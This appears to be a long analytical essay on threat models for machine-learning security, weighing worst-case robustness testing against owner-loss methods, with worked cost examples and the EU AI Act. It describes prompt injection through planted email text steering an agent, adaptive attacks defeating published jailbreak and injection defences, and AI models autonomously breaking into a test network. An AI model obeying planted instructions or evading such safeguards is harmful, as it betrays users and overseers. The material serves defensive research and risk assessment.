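OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as a setting for "higher-risk users", which fits Hermon and colleagues' rule. Everyone who turns the mode on loses the same tools, but a leak harms an executive with confidential files far more than someone planning a holiday. If the mode were on by default, most users would lose useful features to prevent an attack that would do them little harm. Leaving it off by default means that people at high risk are protected only if they know they are at high risk.

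OpenAI introduced warning labels for riskier features. *Elevated Risk labels* concedes that some network features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's safeguards. The labels let the company offer these features anyway and leave the decision to users, who know how much harm a leak would do but have little idea how likely one is.

Developers who build their own agents get advice similar to CaMeL's approach. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells them never to let untrusted data drive an agent directly, and to extract only specific fields from it, such as one option from a fixed list. A field that can hold only "approved" or "rejected" cannot hold an instruction. The developer must decide in advance which fields the task needs, and loses the rest of the document.

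Fortune reported that OpenAI advises ordinary users to give agents specific instructions rather than broad access and vague directions. In the 2025 email attack, the user had asked ChatGPT to read and check every source that might have information about a new employee. A narrower request might have kept the agent away from the planted text, but to write one, the user would have needed to know which emails mattered, which is what the agent was supposed to find out.

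## Why many researchers assume the strongest attacker

Many researchers test defences against an adaptive attacker with white-box knowledge and plenty of computing power, even though phishers mostly just blur and crop logos to evade detection. The main reason is that tailored attacks often succeed where standard ones fail. In one case, an agent with four prompt injection defences stopped every standard attack, but tailored attacks sometimes got through. In many other cases, the gap is much larger.

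### When the secret gets out

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key had to stay secret, and users could change it at will. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to machine learning. If a defence works only while attackers don't know how it works, the whole system is at risk once they find out.

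A cipher's users can replace a leaked key in minutes, but a classifier usually has no small secret that can be replaced so easily. An owner who relied on hiding the design would have to build a new defence once outsiders learned it. This does happen, as Cylance found after selling its detector to home users.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a defence works. In 2023, researchers found that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Soon afterwards, some commercial models resisted the same attacks. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders still don't know whether those models had become more robust or their providers had added a safeguard that a slightly different attack would get past.

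Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) share this worry in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacks against language models is making no real progress. They accept that companies' layered and partly secret defences have protected users from harmful content, but argue that the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing those defences properly, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which runs a layered defence of this kind.

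### A ceiling on the damage

If a defence holds against an attacker who knows everything and can try anything within the rules, it also holds against one who knows less or can do less. In slightly simplified notation, Schwinn and colleagues define the worst case for an input $x$ as

$$W(x)=\max_{x'\in\mathcal{C}(x)} d\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of altered inputs the attacker can choose, and $d$ measures how much the model's answer changes. A weaker attacker can choose only from a subset of these inputs, so the largest change it can cause is no greater.

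Nobody can compute $W$ exactly for most practical models, so researchers try to bracket it:

$$\underline{W}(x)\le W(x)\le \overline{W}(x)$$

An attack supplies the lower figure, since the worst case is at least as bad as the damage the attack does. The upper figure comes from a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change can do more than a certain amount of damage. Suppose attacks fool a model on 26 of 100 pictures, and certificates prove that 40 of the others are safe. The worst case is then between 26 and 60 errors. White-box knowledge makes attacks stronger, which raises the lower figure toward the true worst case.

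Only a certificate puts an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, and certificates are rarely practical. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that most certification methods either don't scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation, and that the gap between the certified limit and what tested attacks achieve is usually wide. Most published "worst-case" results therefore report the strongest attack that somebody tried.

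For images, that is often close enough, because white-box attacks on undefended image models almost always succeed. Language models are harder to attack automatically because text changes a word or a token at a time, so a program can't follow the gradient in tiny steps as it can with colour values. Both papers report that skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. A language model may therefore survive a white-box test only because the search for attacks was poor.

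The ceiling also applies only to attackers who stay within the threat model's limits. For example, a certificate for colour changes of up to 8/255 gives no assurance against an attacker who uses a sticker.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Anyone who can choose the attacker can make almost any defence look good. A filter that blocks 500 known jailbreaks will get a perfect score on a test made up of those 500. Rando and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem. Many studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence filters answers with a similar model, the filter and the judge will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a near-perfect score while those answers still reach the user.

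Researchers learned from experience to distrust such scores. According to Schwinn and colleagues, adaptive attacks have got past more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. These were often standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published.

Simple checks could have caught some of these mistakes. An attack should do better when it gets more computation. An image defence should also fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture. If the defence still seems to hold, something is wrong with the test. The second check doesn't carry over to language models, since even attacks with no limit on the text often fail without a lot of manual work.

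Schwinn and colleagues doubted that anyone would re-test language-model defences on the same scale, because each test takes so much computation and effort. Later in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) reported attacks that got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

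The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This partly supports the concern about resources, since few university groups could have done the same work. It also shows that people who work for system owners see a use for this kind of test.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They make an exception for defences that, like good ciphers, would take an infeasible amount of computation to break, but not for those that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours.

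An owner might object that needing a day on a cluster would deter a spammer who earns almost nothing per message, and that this may be all the protection the owner needs. But once one attacker has found a universal jailbreak or built a kit like TheMailer, others can use it for much less money.

### Slurs and hidden keys

Researchers also defend artificial tests because fixed rules let them measure progress. RobustBench can track the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74% only because the limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel stayed at 8/255. Tests of language models have no equivalent rules, because researchers disagree about which answers are harmful, attackers can write whatever they like, and companies change their models without notice. Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. independently reached this diagnosis but recommend different remedies.

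Schwinn and colleagues want academics to spend more of their effort on small, well-defined problems. They suggest, for example, testing only whether an attack can get a model to use slurs. A program can detect slurs fairly reliably, whereas the language models used to judge harmfulness are often only slightly better than guessing.

They also suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives one particular input. The researchers know that this input exists, so if an attack fails to extract the key, the attack was too weak. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failed attack could mean either that the model is safe or that the attack is weak. Companies could supply such models with defences that imitate their own, which academics can't see.

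Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work mainly on open models and to stop competing to break the newest commercial ones. Universities can't match companies' computing power, but they are freer to be critical, because model providers have to weigh robustness against usefulness and safety start-ups have defences to sell. Academics do have an incentive to break defences, since they can publish the results.

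Rando and colleagues are more tolerant of messy problems. They accept two reasons for research on attacks: finding real vulnerabilities and improving scientific understanding. They ask researchers to state which one a paper is for. A paper on a real vulnerability can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely, as long as the harm is clear and immediate. For a paper meant to improve understanding, researchers should choose a formal problem they can study rigorously. Under this rule, an attack on a commercial chatbot is justified if it exposes a real danger. The rule would also have shortened the argument between Biggio and Berlin, because Biggio was defending research for understanding and Berlin was judging it as protection for a product.

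The two groups also view filters like Anthropic's differently. Schwinn and colleagues count them as a new opportunity, because a filter can scan the text a language model writes, while an image classifier outputs only a label. Rando and colleagues cite the same filters as an example of complex systems that outsiders can't evaluate. They warn that newer models may be harder to attack on average and still fail in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable.

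Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may solve small problems and still leave real systems exposed. A real attacker has to get past input filters, output filters and monitoring of user behaviour, none of which appears in a test with a hidden key. People have also found simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed and that jailbroke most of the leading models of the time.

Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. This is persuasive for anyone trying to make a model robust by itself, but less so for system owners, who can sometimes avoid the problem. Facebook did not need an image classifier that withstood pixel changes of up to 8/255 to catch spammers, because it could also look at how their accounts behaved.

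### What secrecy was worth across 181 models

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured what an attacker gains from knowing whether an image model has a defence. They ran nine attacks on 181 models. The attacker could not query the target, so had to alter pictures to fool a practice model and then try them on the target, staying within RobustBench's usual limits on how much a picture may be changed.

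The table shows how often the targets misclassified pictures altered by one of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker's practice model | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

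The attack did more damage when the practice model matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, an attacker who practised on an undefended model added only 3.4 percentage points to the ordinary error rate, compared with 17.19 points after practising on a defended model. None of the nine attacks added more than 4.61 points with an undefended practice model, so practising on a defended one made the attacker 3.73 times as effective. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended practice models, which made the defences look better than they were.

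This seems to be a good reason for an owner to keep quiet. But Fenaux and colleagues also used game theory to work out how much secrecy helps against an attacker who thinks about what the owner is likely to do. If an owner announces that its ImageNet model is defended, the attacker practises on a defended model and causes errors on 36.41% of pictures. An owner who says nothing can instead use the undefended model for a random share $q$ of the time. The best $q$ makes both practice models equally good for the attacker:

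$$58.16\,q+30.01\,(1-q)=34.84\,q+36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives $q\approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.34 points, but the owner had to leave the model undefended more than a fifth of the time to achieve this. On CIFAR-10, secrecy did not lower the error rate against this attack, because the defended model was the better choice whichever practice model the attacker used.

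Announcing the choice hurt the owner in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their results point that way, but the losses are so small that the study supports the opposing view at least as well. Secrecy helped a great deal against attackers who guessed wrong, but hardly at all against those who assumed a defence was there. An owner can benefit from wrong guesses while they last but shouldn't count on them. The result applies only to announcing that a defence exists. Publishing the type of defence, or the model itself, would probably help attackers more.

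### A break-in for $168

AI is reducing the skill and time that sophisticated attacks take, which weakens the usual argument that they demand too much of both to be worth expecting. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In threat-model terms, the attacker's capability grows while their goal stays the same.

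*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 observers had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the warnings. On 24 November, the UK cyber agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a statement on software that lets AI agents search a network for ways in. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises its findings. AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. But they exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen.

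This evidence supports the owners' view. AI has made ordinary attacks cheaper, so a company with a limited budget should look for forgotten keys and unprotected APIs before it buys a robust model.

A test published a week later is less reassuring. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

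A fall of that size can make an unprofitable attack profitable. Suppose a criminal would earn $20,000 from a break-in and expects one attempt in 100 to succeed. Each attempt is worth $200 on average, so the criminal loses money if an attempt costs $429 and makes money if it costs $168.

The simulated network followed many recommended practices, so good practice may offer less protection against these models than against the tools in use in November. On the day the results came out, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risk calculation. But the test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that no security team was watching. A security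 team might well have noticed an attack as noisy as those in the November statement.

These were attacks on networks, so they don't show that evasion of machine-learning models has become common. But they weaken one reason not to expect it, which is Berlin's point that building the attack tool is the expensive part. According to Constantin, the models in the test built and repaired their own tools. They may therefore be able to do much of that work, although the noise reported in November suggests that current tools are still bad at hiding their traces. Cost still rules out many sophisticated attacks, but an owner choosing a defence that has to last several years shouldn't rely on this remaining true.

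### Sound, or worth buying

A worst-case test can show whether a defence does what its designers claim. If they say it stops prompt injections and an informed attacker gets through 90% of the time, the claim is false, however rare such attackers are. The test can also show that a defence works only while attackers don't know how it works.

Whether an owner should buy the defence depends on who attacks. Suppose it stops 99% of crude attacks but only 10% of informed ones. If 2% of attacks are informed, the share that gets through is

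$$0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.01=0.028$$

or 2.8%, which many owners would gladly pay for. If cheap AI tools raise the informed share to half, 45.5% get through. The worst-case test supplied the 90%, but nothing in it could tell the owner whether the informed share was 2% or 50%. A defence that held informed attackers to 5% would make the question much less important, because at most 5% of attacks would get through whatever the mix. That is the best practical reason for an owner to want worst-case robustness.

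Even then, the owner needs to know how much harm a successful attack would do and how the defence affects ordinary use. For a spam filter, a few informed attackers hardly matter. For a filter against weapons misuse, one informed attacker could matter more than thousands of failed attempts, so the worst-case result deserves far more weight. The owner still can't decide what to buy from that result alone. Anthropic's prototype held up well against red teamers, but it refused too many requests for the company to sell it.

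## Methods that start a threat model from the owner's losses

Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways for an owner to judge which attacks matter and which defences are worth paying for. They have tried some of these methods on real systems or real data, but have not shown that any of them reduced an owner's losses to attackers.

### Three comparisons and a "maybe"

Apruzzese and colleagues divide the decision about whether to adopt a defence into three comparisons. The owner first compares what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost them. The attack is very likely if the gain is large and the cost is low, and unlikely if the gain is small and the cost is high. The owner then compares this likelihood with the damage the attack would cause to get the risk, and finally compares the risk with the cost of the defence. The defence is worth having if the risk is high and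 its cost is low, not worth having if the risk is low and its cost is high, and "maybe" worth having in the other two cases.

This builds on older advice from Battista Biggio, the researcher in the exchange with Sophos, and Fabio Roli, who told designers to model the attacker, simulate the attack and develop a defence if the attack has a relevant impact. Apruzzese and colleagues add that even a very damaging attack may not justify a defence if nobody is likely to carry it out. They also want the attacker's costs to include human work, and suggest estimating it from the time someone took to write the attack's code, which a project's records often show. That estimate would leave out the years of experience that let the person write the code in that time.

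The method is easy to use because it needs only rough estimates, but it gives no answer when the risk is high and the defence is expensive, which is when an owner most needs help. Apruzzese and colleagues presented it as a position and did not test it.

Raff and colleagues give managers a three-part procedure. Staff or an outside specialist first list the company's uses of machine learning, the plausible attacks on each and the circumstances in which they could happen. Developers then make the models at highest risk more robust, preferably with defences that use knowledge of the particular problem, which can work better and cost less than general ones. Finally, the company changes the process around the model. Microsoft, for example, could have had people check the data coming into its Tay chatbot and approve each update. Raff and colleagues consider the cost of such checks minor compared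 with the public-relations damage or the cost of building a robust Tay.

They list robust training before changes to the process, but their argument supports the opposite order, since changing the process may make the robust model unnecessary.

### Repairs outside the model

Raff and colleagues recommend some fixes from ordinary security. An owner can protect against poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label. If someone later alters either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker would then have to tamper with the data before it reaches the labellers, or get hired as a labeller. The owner could also restore an earlier, clean version. Signatures don't protect against data that was already bad when the owner signed it, which is the main danger for companies that collect data from public sources.

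To protect against data theft, the owner can keep the original data on a machine with no network connection and put hidden marks in the working copy, which help the owner recognise the data if a competitor uses it. To protect against model stealing and evasion, the owner can examine who is sending the queries. For example, a translation service customer who appears to live in France but sends queries in many language pairs, none of which includes French, may be copying the model.

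Raff and colleagues applied such fixes on paper to eight past incidents and published attacks. For a system that recognises speakers by voice, they suggested also requiring a registered telephone. They thought one attack, which copied a translation model for a single pair of languages, needed no fix. The service offered more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to copy all of it and might as well build a rival service. These judgements are sensible, but the right fix is easier to find once the attack is known, and nobody has tried the procedure on a company that did not yet know what would go wrong.

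### What counts as a successful attack

An owner can also change what counts as success in a security test. In ordinary penetration tests, testers usually try to steal passwords, copy data or take control of a server. An AI system can do serious harm without any of these, so Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that an attack succeeds when it makes the system violate an operational objective, meaning a result the system is meant to achieve.

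One example is an assistant that helps a security team sort through alerts. The tester first writes down an objective precise enough to test, such as that no serious incident may be closed without an analyst's confirmation. The tester then lists the assistant's actions that affect this objective, such as writing summaries and rating severity, and the places where an outsider could plant text, such as web pages and email headers. Next, the tester decides what will count as failure, for instance a summary that leaves out evidence of a break-in. The tester then runs the same alert through the assistant with and without planted text, repeating each version many times because the assistant's answers vary. Finally, the tester reports how the attacker's action led to the broken objective and how often it worked.

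The test has five possible results:

- An attacker can make the system violate an objective.
- An attacker can do so only under particular settings or permissions.
- An attacker can influence the system, but not enough to violate an objective.
- The system makes mistakes, but no attacker could feasibly cause them.
- The tester finds nothing under the assumed threat model.

These distinctions would have helped in the tests on cars. If the objective is that a car never brakes hard without a reason, a false speed limit that appears only on the dashboard belongs in the third group, even though it would count as a complete success in an attack success rate.

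Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no test results, and they leave open how to score severity and how many successful trials are enough. Their method also doesn't estimate costs. An owner could learn from it that a planted web page makes the assistant close serious incidents in 8% of trials, but would still have to work out what those failures would cost.

### A questionnaire that ranks attacks

The other methods require someone who can name the plausible attacks, which most of the practitioners Mink interviewed could not have done. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a risk assessment for owners who know their own system but not the research on attacks.

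The owner describes the system and picks one possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee. A questionnaire then asks about the model, about what this attacker can reach, and about how bad various failures would be. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system. The rest is automatic. FRAME has a list of attacks, the conditions each one requires, and a database of success rates taken from published papers. It gives each attack a score out of ten:

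$$S=10\,\big[1-(1-F_dR_d)(1-F_pR_p)\big]\,I$$

$F$ is how feasible the attack is for this attacker, and $R$ is the success rate in the most similar published experiments. The letters $d$ and $p$ stand for digital attacks, such as sending a file, and physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a sign. $I$ is the impact. If an attack causes several kinds of harm with severities $s_1, s_2$ and so on, each between 0 and 1, then

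$$I=1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots$$

The paper prints this formula without the first "1 −", which would make the impact fall as the harm gets worse. The version above follows the paper's text. For example, if a digital attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 75%, and no physical version exists, the bracket equals 0.6. With harms of severity 0.8 and 0.5, the impact is $1-0.2\times0.5=0.9$, so the attack scores 5.4.

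Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems: an online shop's ranking of customer reviews, a malware filter for email, a traffic controller for mobile networks, a satellite's beam scheduler, an image-quality ranker and a product-relevance classifier. For the review ranking, they chose an attacker who poses as a buyer. The two highest scores, 5.98 and 5.59, went to attacks that push misleading reviews up the page. Attacks that slow the system down or copy the model scored below 3. The owners agreed and said that users or administrators would soon notice a slowdown. For the email filter, privacy attacks ranked unusually high because of the sensitive data and the rules that protect it.

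The system owners consistently agreed with the rankings, and three experts on adversarial machine learning gave them an average of nine out of ten for accuracy. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts discussed each case as a group after seeing FRAME's answer, and the owners who judged the rankings had also filled in the questionnaires. A better test would ask the experts for their own rankings before showing them FRAME's, then compare the two.

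The scores have other weaknesses. FRAME rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on a system gets 1, even if that attack is very hard. The list therefore helps an owner decide which attack to look at first, but is less useful for deciding whether to spend money on any of them. Published success rates come mostly from laboratories, and 56% of the publications in the database are about computer vision. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the automatically extracted records and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. The experts also noticed that the questionnaire doesn't ask how many queries an attack needs, a number that made a great difference at Facebook.

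FRAME doesn't choose defences or estimate what they cost. In one demonstration, though, Shapira and colleagues recalculated the review ranking's scores after adversarial training. They multiplied the old score of 5.98 by 30%, the success rate of attacks after such training, and got 1.80. But the old score already included a success rate, so the calculation exaggerates the benefit. If that rate had been 60%, for example, a fall to 30% should only have halved the score.

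FRAME's largest omission is the attacker's motive. Its "likelihood" is the chance that an attack works if somebody tries it, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues also ask whether anybody would gain from trying.

### Attackers with a budget

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, build the attacker's motive into the model's training. They work with tables of facts about a customer or a payment, where the price of a change matters to the attacker and the usual limit on its size makes little sense. A change of 8/255 in a pixel is hard to see, but nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is small in the same sense.

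Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the distance limit with a budget in dollars. In a second version, the attacker goes ahead only if

$$g-c\ge\tau$$

where $g$ is the gain from fooling the model, $c$ is the total price of the faked details and $\tau$ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. This attacker will spend more on a large loan than on a small one.

Using a public collection of about 600,000 card and online payments, one study priced a different device at 10 cents, a new email address at 20 cents and another type of payment card at $20, roughly what a card cost on criminal marketplaces. An attacker with $10 could fake the device and the address but not the card. On average across three kinds of model, that attacker got 45% of the payments past the model, and one with $30 got 57% past. Against one type of neural network with no defence, almost every attack worked, and the average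 profit was $125.

The simplest defence is to ignore everything that an attacker can change. The table shows what this does to ordinary accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary model | Model that ignores changeable details | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting automated Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Spotting fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting who will repay a home loan | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

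This defence barely reduces the model's usefulness for Twitter accounts, so Kireev and colleagues didn't train a robust model for them. It makes the home-loan model nearly useless, so there they used adversarial training, with budgets in place of the pixel limit.

A model trained against a fixed budget resisted attackers who spent less than that budget, but those who spent far more made high profits. On home loans, training with the same budget for every applicant gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers, and a budget of $4,000 increased their profits. Training that matched the budget to the size of the loan did better. When Kireev and colleagues protected only the loans that would bring an attacker more than $1 million, the attack success rate still fell by 40% with no effect on accuracy.

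An owner doesn't need to know the attacker's costs exactly. If a model is robust against an attacker who pays $5 for a fake email address, it is also robust against one who has to pay $10. To be safe, the owner can therefore assume low prices, but this makes the assumed attacker stronger and usually reduces the model's accuracy. On the payment data, training against an attacker with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that a model that ignored the changeable details did better.

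The method's weak point is its prices, which Kireev and colleagues based on hypothetical scenarios. They assumed, for example, that faking an extra dollar of income costs a dollar. They tested the method on public data but not with a working lender.

The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | What the owner must supply | What the owner gets | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Rough estimates of gain, damage and costs | "Yes", "no" or "maybe" for each defence | None |
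| Raff and colleagues | Time from staff or a specialist | A list of risks, with fixes in and around the model | Fixes applied on paper to eight past cases |
| Allahbakhsh and colleagues | Precise objectives and a system to test | Evidence that an attacker can or cannot violate them | An invented example |
| Shapira and colleagues | A completed questionnaire | A ranked list of attacks | Six working systems |
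| Kireev and colleagues | A price for each fake and a gain for each success | A model trained against profitable attacks | Three public datasets |

### An online lender's choice

No single proposal covers every step from an owner's losses to a choice of defence, but an owner can combine them. Suppose an online lender makes 100,000 loans a year to honest customers, at a profit of $300 each. It lends up to $15,000 per loan and uses a model to reject fraudulent applications. All figures in this example are illustrative.

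The lender loses money when a fraudster doesn't repay, when an honest customer is refused or gives up, and when it pays for staff and computing. The lender considers three kinds of attacker. Some people forge payslips to get a loan in their own name, and most of them repay part of it. A criminal ring applies with stolen identities. A specialist could build a copy of the fraud model from public loan data and work out which details to fake.

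| Attacker | Applications a year | Attacker's costs | Share accepted | Attacker's gain per loan | Lender's loss per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip forgers | 1,000 | $50 each | 30% | $500 | $1,000 |
| Identity ring | 300 | $400 each | 20% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | $400 each, plus $900,000 for tools | 50% | $15,000 | $15,000 |

A forger makes an average of $0.3\times500-50=\$100$ per application, and the ring makes $0.2\times15{,}000-400=\$2{,}600$, so both will carry on. The specialist would spend $940,000 to take $750,000, so it stays away. Without further controls, the lender loses $300,000 a year to forgers and $900,000 to the ring.

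The lender can choose from three controls. It could have staff review every loan above $10,000, set a query limit of one application a month for each verified identity, or train a robust model.

| Control | Effect on attackers | Effect on honest customers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | Ring and specialist ask for $10,000 to avoid it | 400 give up during the delay | $240,000 |
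| Query limit | Acceptance falls to 20% for forgers and 10% for the ring | 100 can't correct a mistake and leave | $50,000 |
| Robust training | Acceptance falls to 20% for forgers (15% with the query limit) and 5% for the specialist | The model refuses another 1,000 | $350,000 |

The costs include $300 in lost profit per customer. Robust training, for example, costs $50,000 in computing and staff and $300,000 in lost business. It doesn't affect the ring, whose applications contain real people's details.

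The next table adds the lender's fraud losses to the cost of the controls. The middle column uses the estimates above, and the last column assumes the specialist's tools cost $90,000 instead of $900,000.

| Controls | Total with $900,000 tools | Total with $90,000 tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.20 million | $1.95 million |
| Manual review | $1.14 million | $1.64 million |
| Query limit | **$0.70 million** | $1.45 million |
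| Robust training | $1.45 million | $1.45 million |
| Review and query limit | $0.79 million | $1.29 million |
| Review and robust training | $1.39 million | $1.39 million |
| Query limit and robust training | $1.00 million | **$1.00 million** |
| All three | $1.09 million | $1.09 million |

On the first set of estimates, the lender should choose only the query limit. Manual review would be worthwhile on its own, but once the limit has halved the ring's success, review saves only $150,000 and costs $240,000. If the lender had assumed that the ring would keep asking for $15,000 and have its requests reviewed, it would have greatly overestimated the value of review.

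### One estimate wrong by a factor of ten

If the specialist's tools cost only $90,000, the attack makes a profit of $620,000. The lender should then add robust training, because at an acceptance rate of 5% the specialist would have to spend $130,000 to take $75,000, and so would stay away. The lender can't observe what the tools cost, and an error in its estimate can make robust training look like a waste of money when it is the best investment. Such an error is quite possible now that AI agents can build some attack tools.

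If the probability that tools are cheap is $q$, the query limit alone costs an average of $0.70+0.75q$ million dollars, and adding robust training makes the total $1 million whether or not they are cheap. Robust training is therefore worth adding when $q$ is above 40%. The lender may find it easier to judge whether $q$ is above or below 40% than to name an exact price for the tools.

If the ring sends 3,000 applications instead of the estimated 300, the lender should add manual review, which would save $1.5 million. If robust training drives away 100 honest customers instead of the estimated 1,000, the query limit alone is still the cheapest choice by $30,000, with the other estimates unchanged. The lender can find out which estimates are worth more research by trying each at ten times and a tenth of its value.

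The example also works only if the specialist's 5% acceptance rate comes from a worst-case test, in which people who know about the robust model do their best to fool it. The whole method assumes that attackers care about money, so it would be of little use for analysing someone who wants to embarrass the lender.

### Losses that fall on other people

The main objection to these methods is that the owner doesn't bear all the harm. In the ransomware example from Apruzzese and colleagues, a security company protected by its contract may gain if the customer refuses to pay the ransom, because the customer may then pay the company to help recover the data. The company's reputation could still suffer, but its direct losses would justify very little defence.

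Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore described the general problem in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) by comparing cash-machine fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could more easily leave the customer with the loss by claiming that their system was secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

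The lender's calculation leaves out two groups. Honest customers it turns away may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, and victims of identity theft may spend months clearing their names. Suppose each honest customer turned away loses $800, each identity-theft victim loses $2,000, and the specialist's tools are cheap.

| Controls | Lender's total | Honest customers' losses | Identity victims' losses | Everyone's total |
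|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limit | $1.45 million | $0.08 million | $0.16 million | $1.69 million |
| Query limit and robust training | $1.00 million | $0.88 million | $0.06 million | $1.94 million |

The lender would choose robust training, but the query limit alone is better for everyone combined. Robust training prevents 50 identity thefts but turns away 1,000 honest people. If each victim lost more than $7,000, robust training would also be better for everyone combined. A threat model based on the owner's losses can therefore lead to too much defence or too little, depending on whether the attack or the defence does more harm to other people.

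Owners could include these people voluntarily. Using Allahbakhsh and colleagues' method, the lender could set one objective to prevent anyone from receiving a loan in another person's name, and another to limit how many honest applicants the model refuses. FRAME's questions about impact could also cover harm to customers. But the owner writes the objectives and answers the questions, so neither method requires the owner to consider anyone else.

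The law can require a company to consider more than its own losses. The risk management rules in the EU's AI Act concern people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum score on any test, and it ties the measures to the circumstances and the risks.

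As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Article 15 might not cover the lender's fraud model. The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The fraud model therefore probably wouldn't have to meet the standard that a credit-scoring model would, even though it wrongly refuses 1,000 honest customers as suspected fraudsters.
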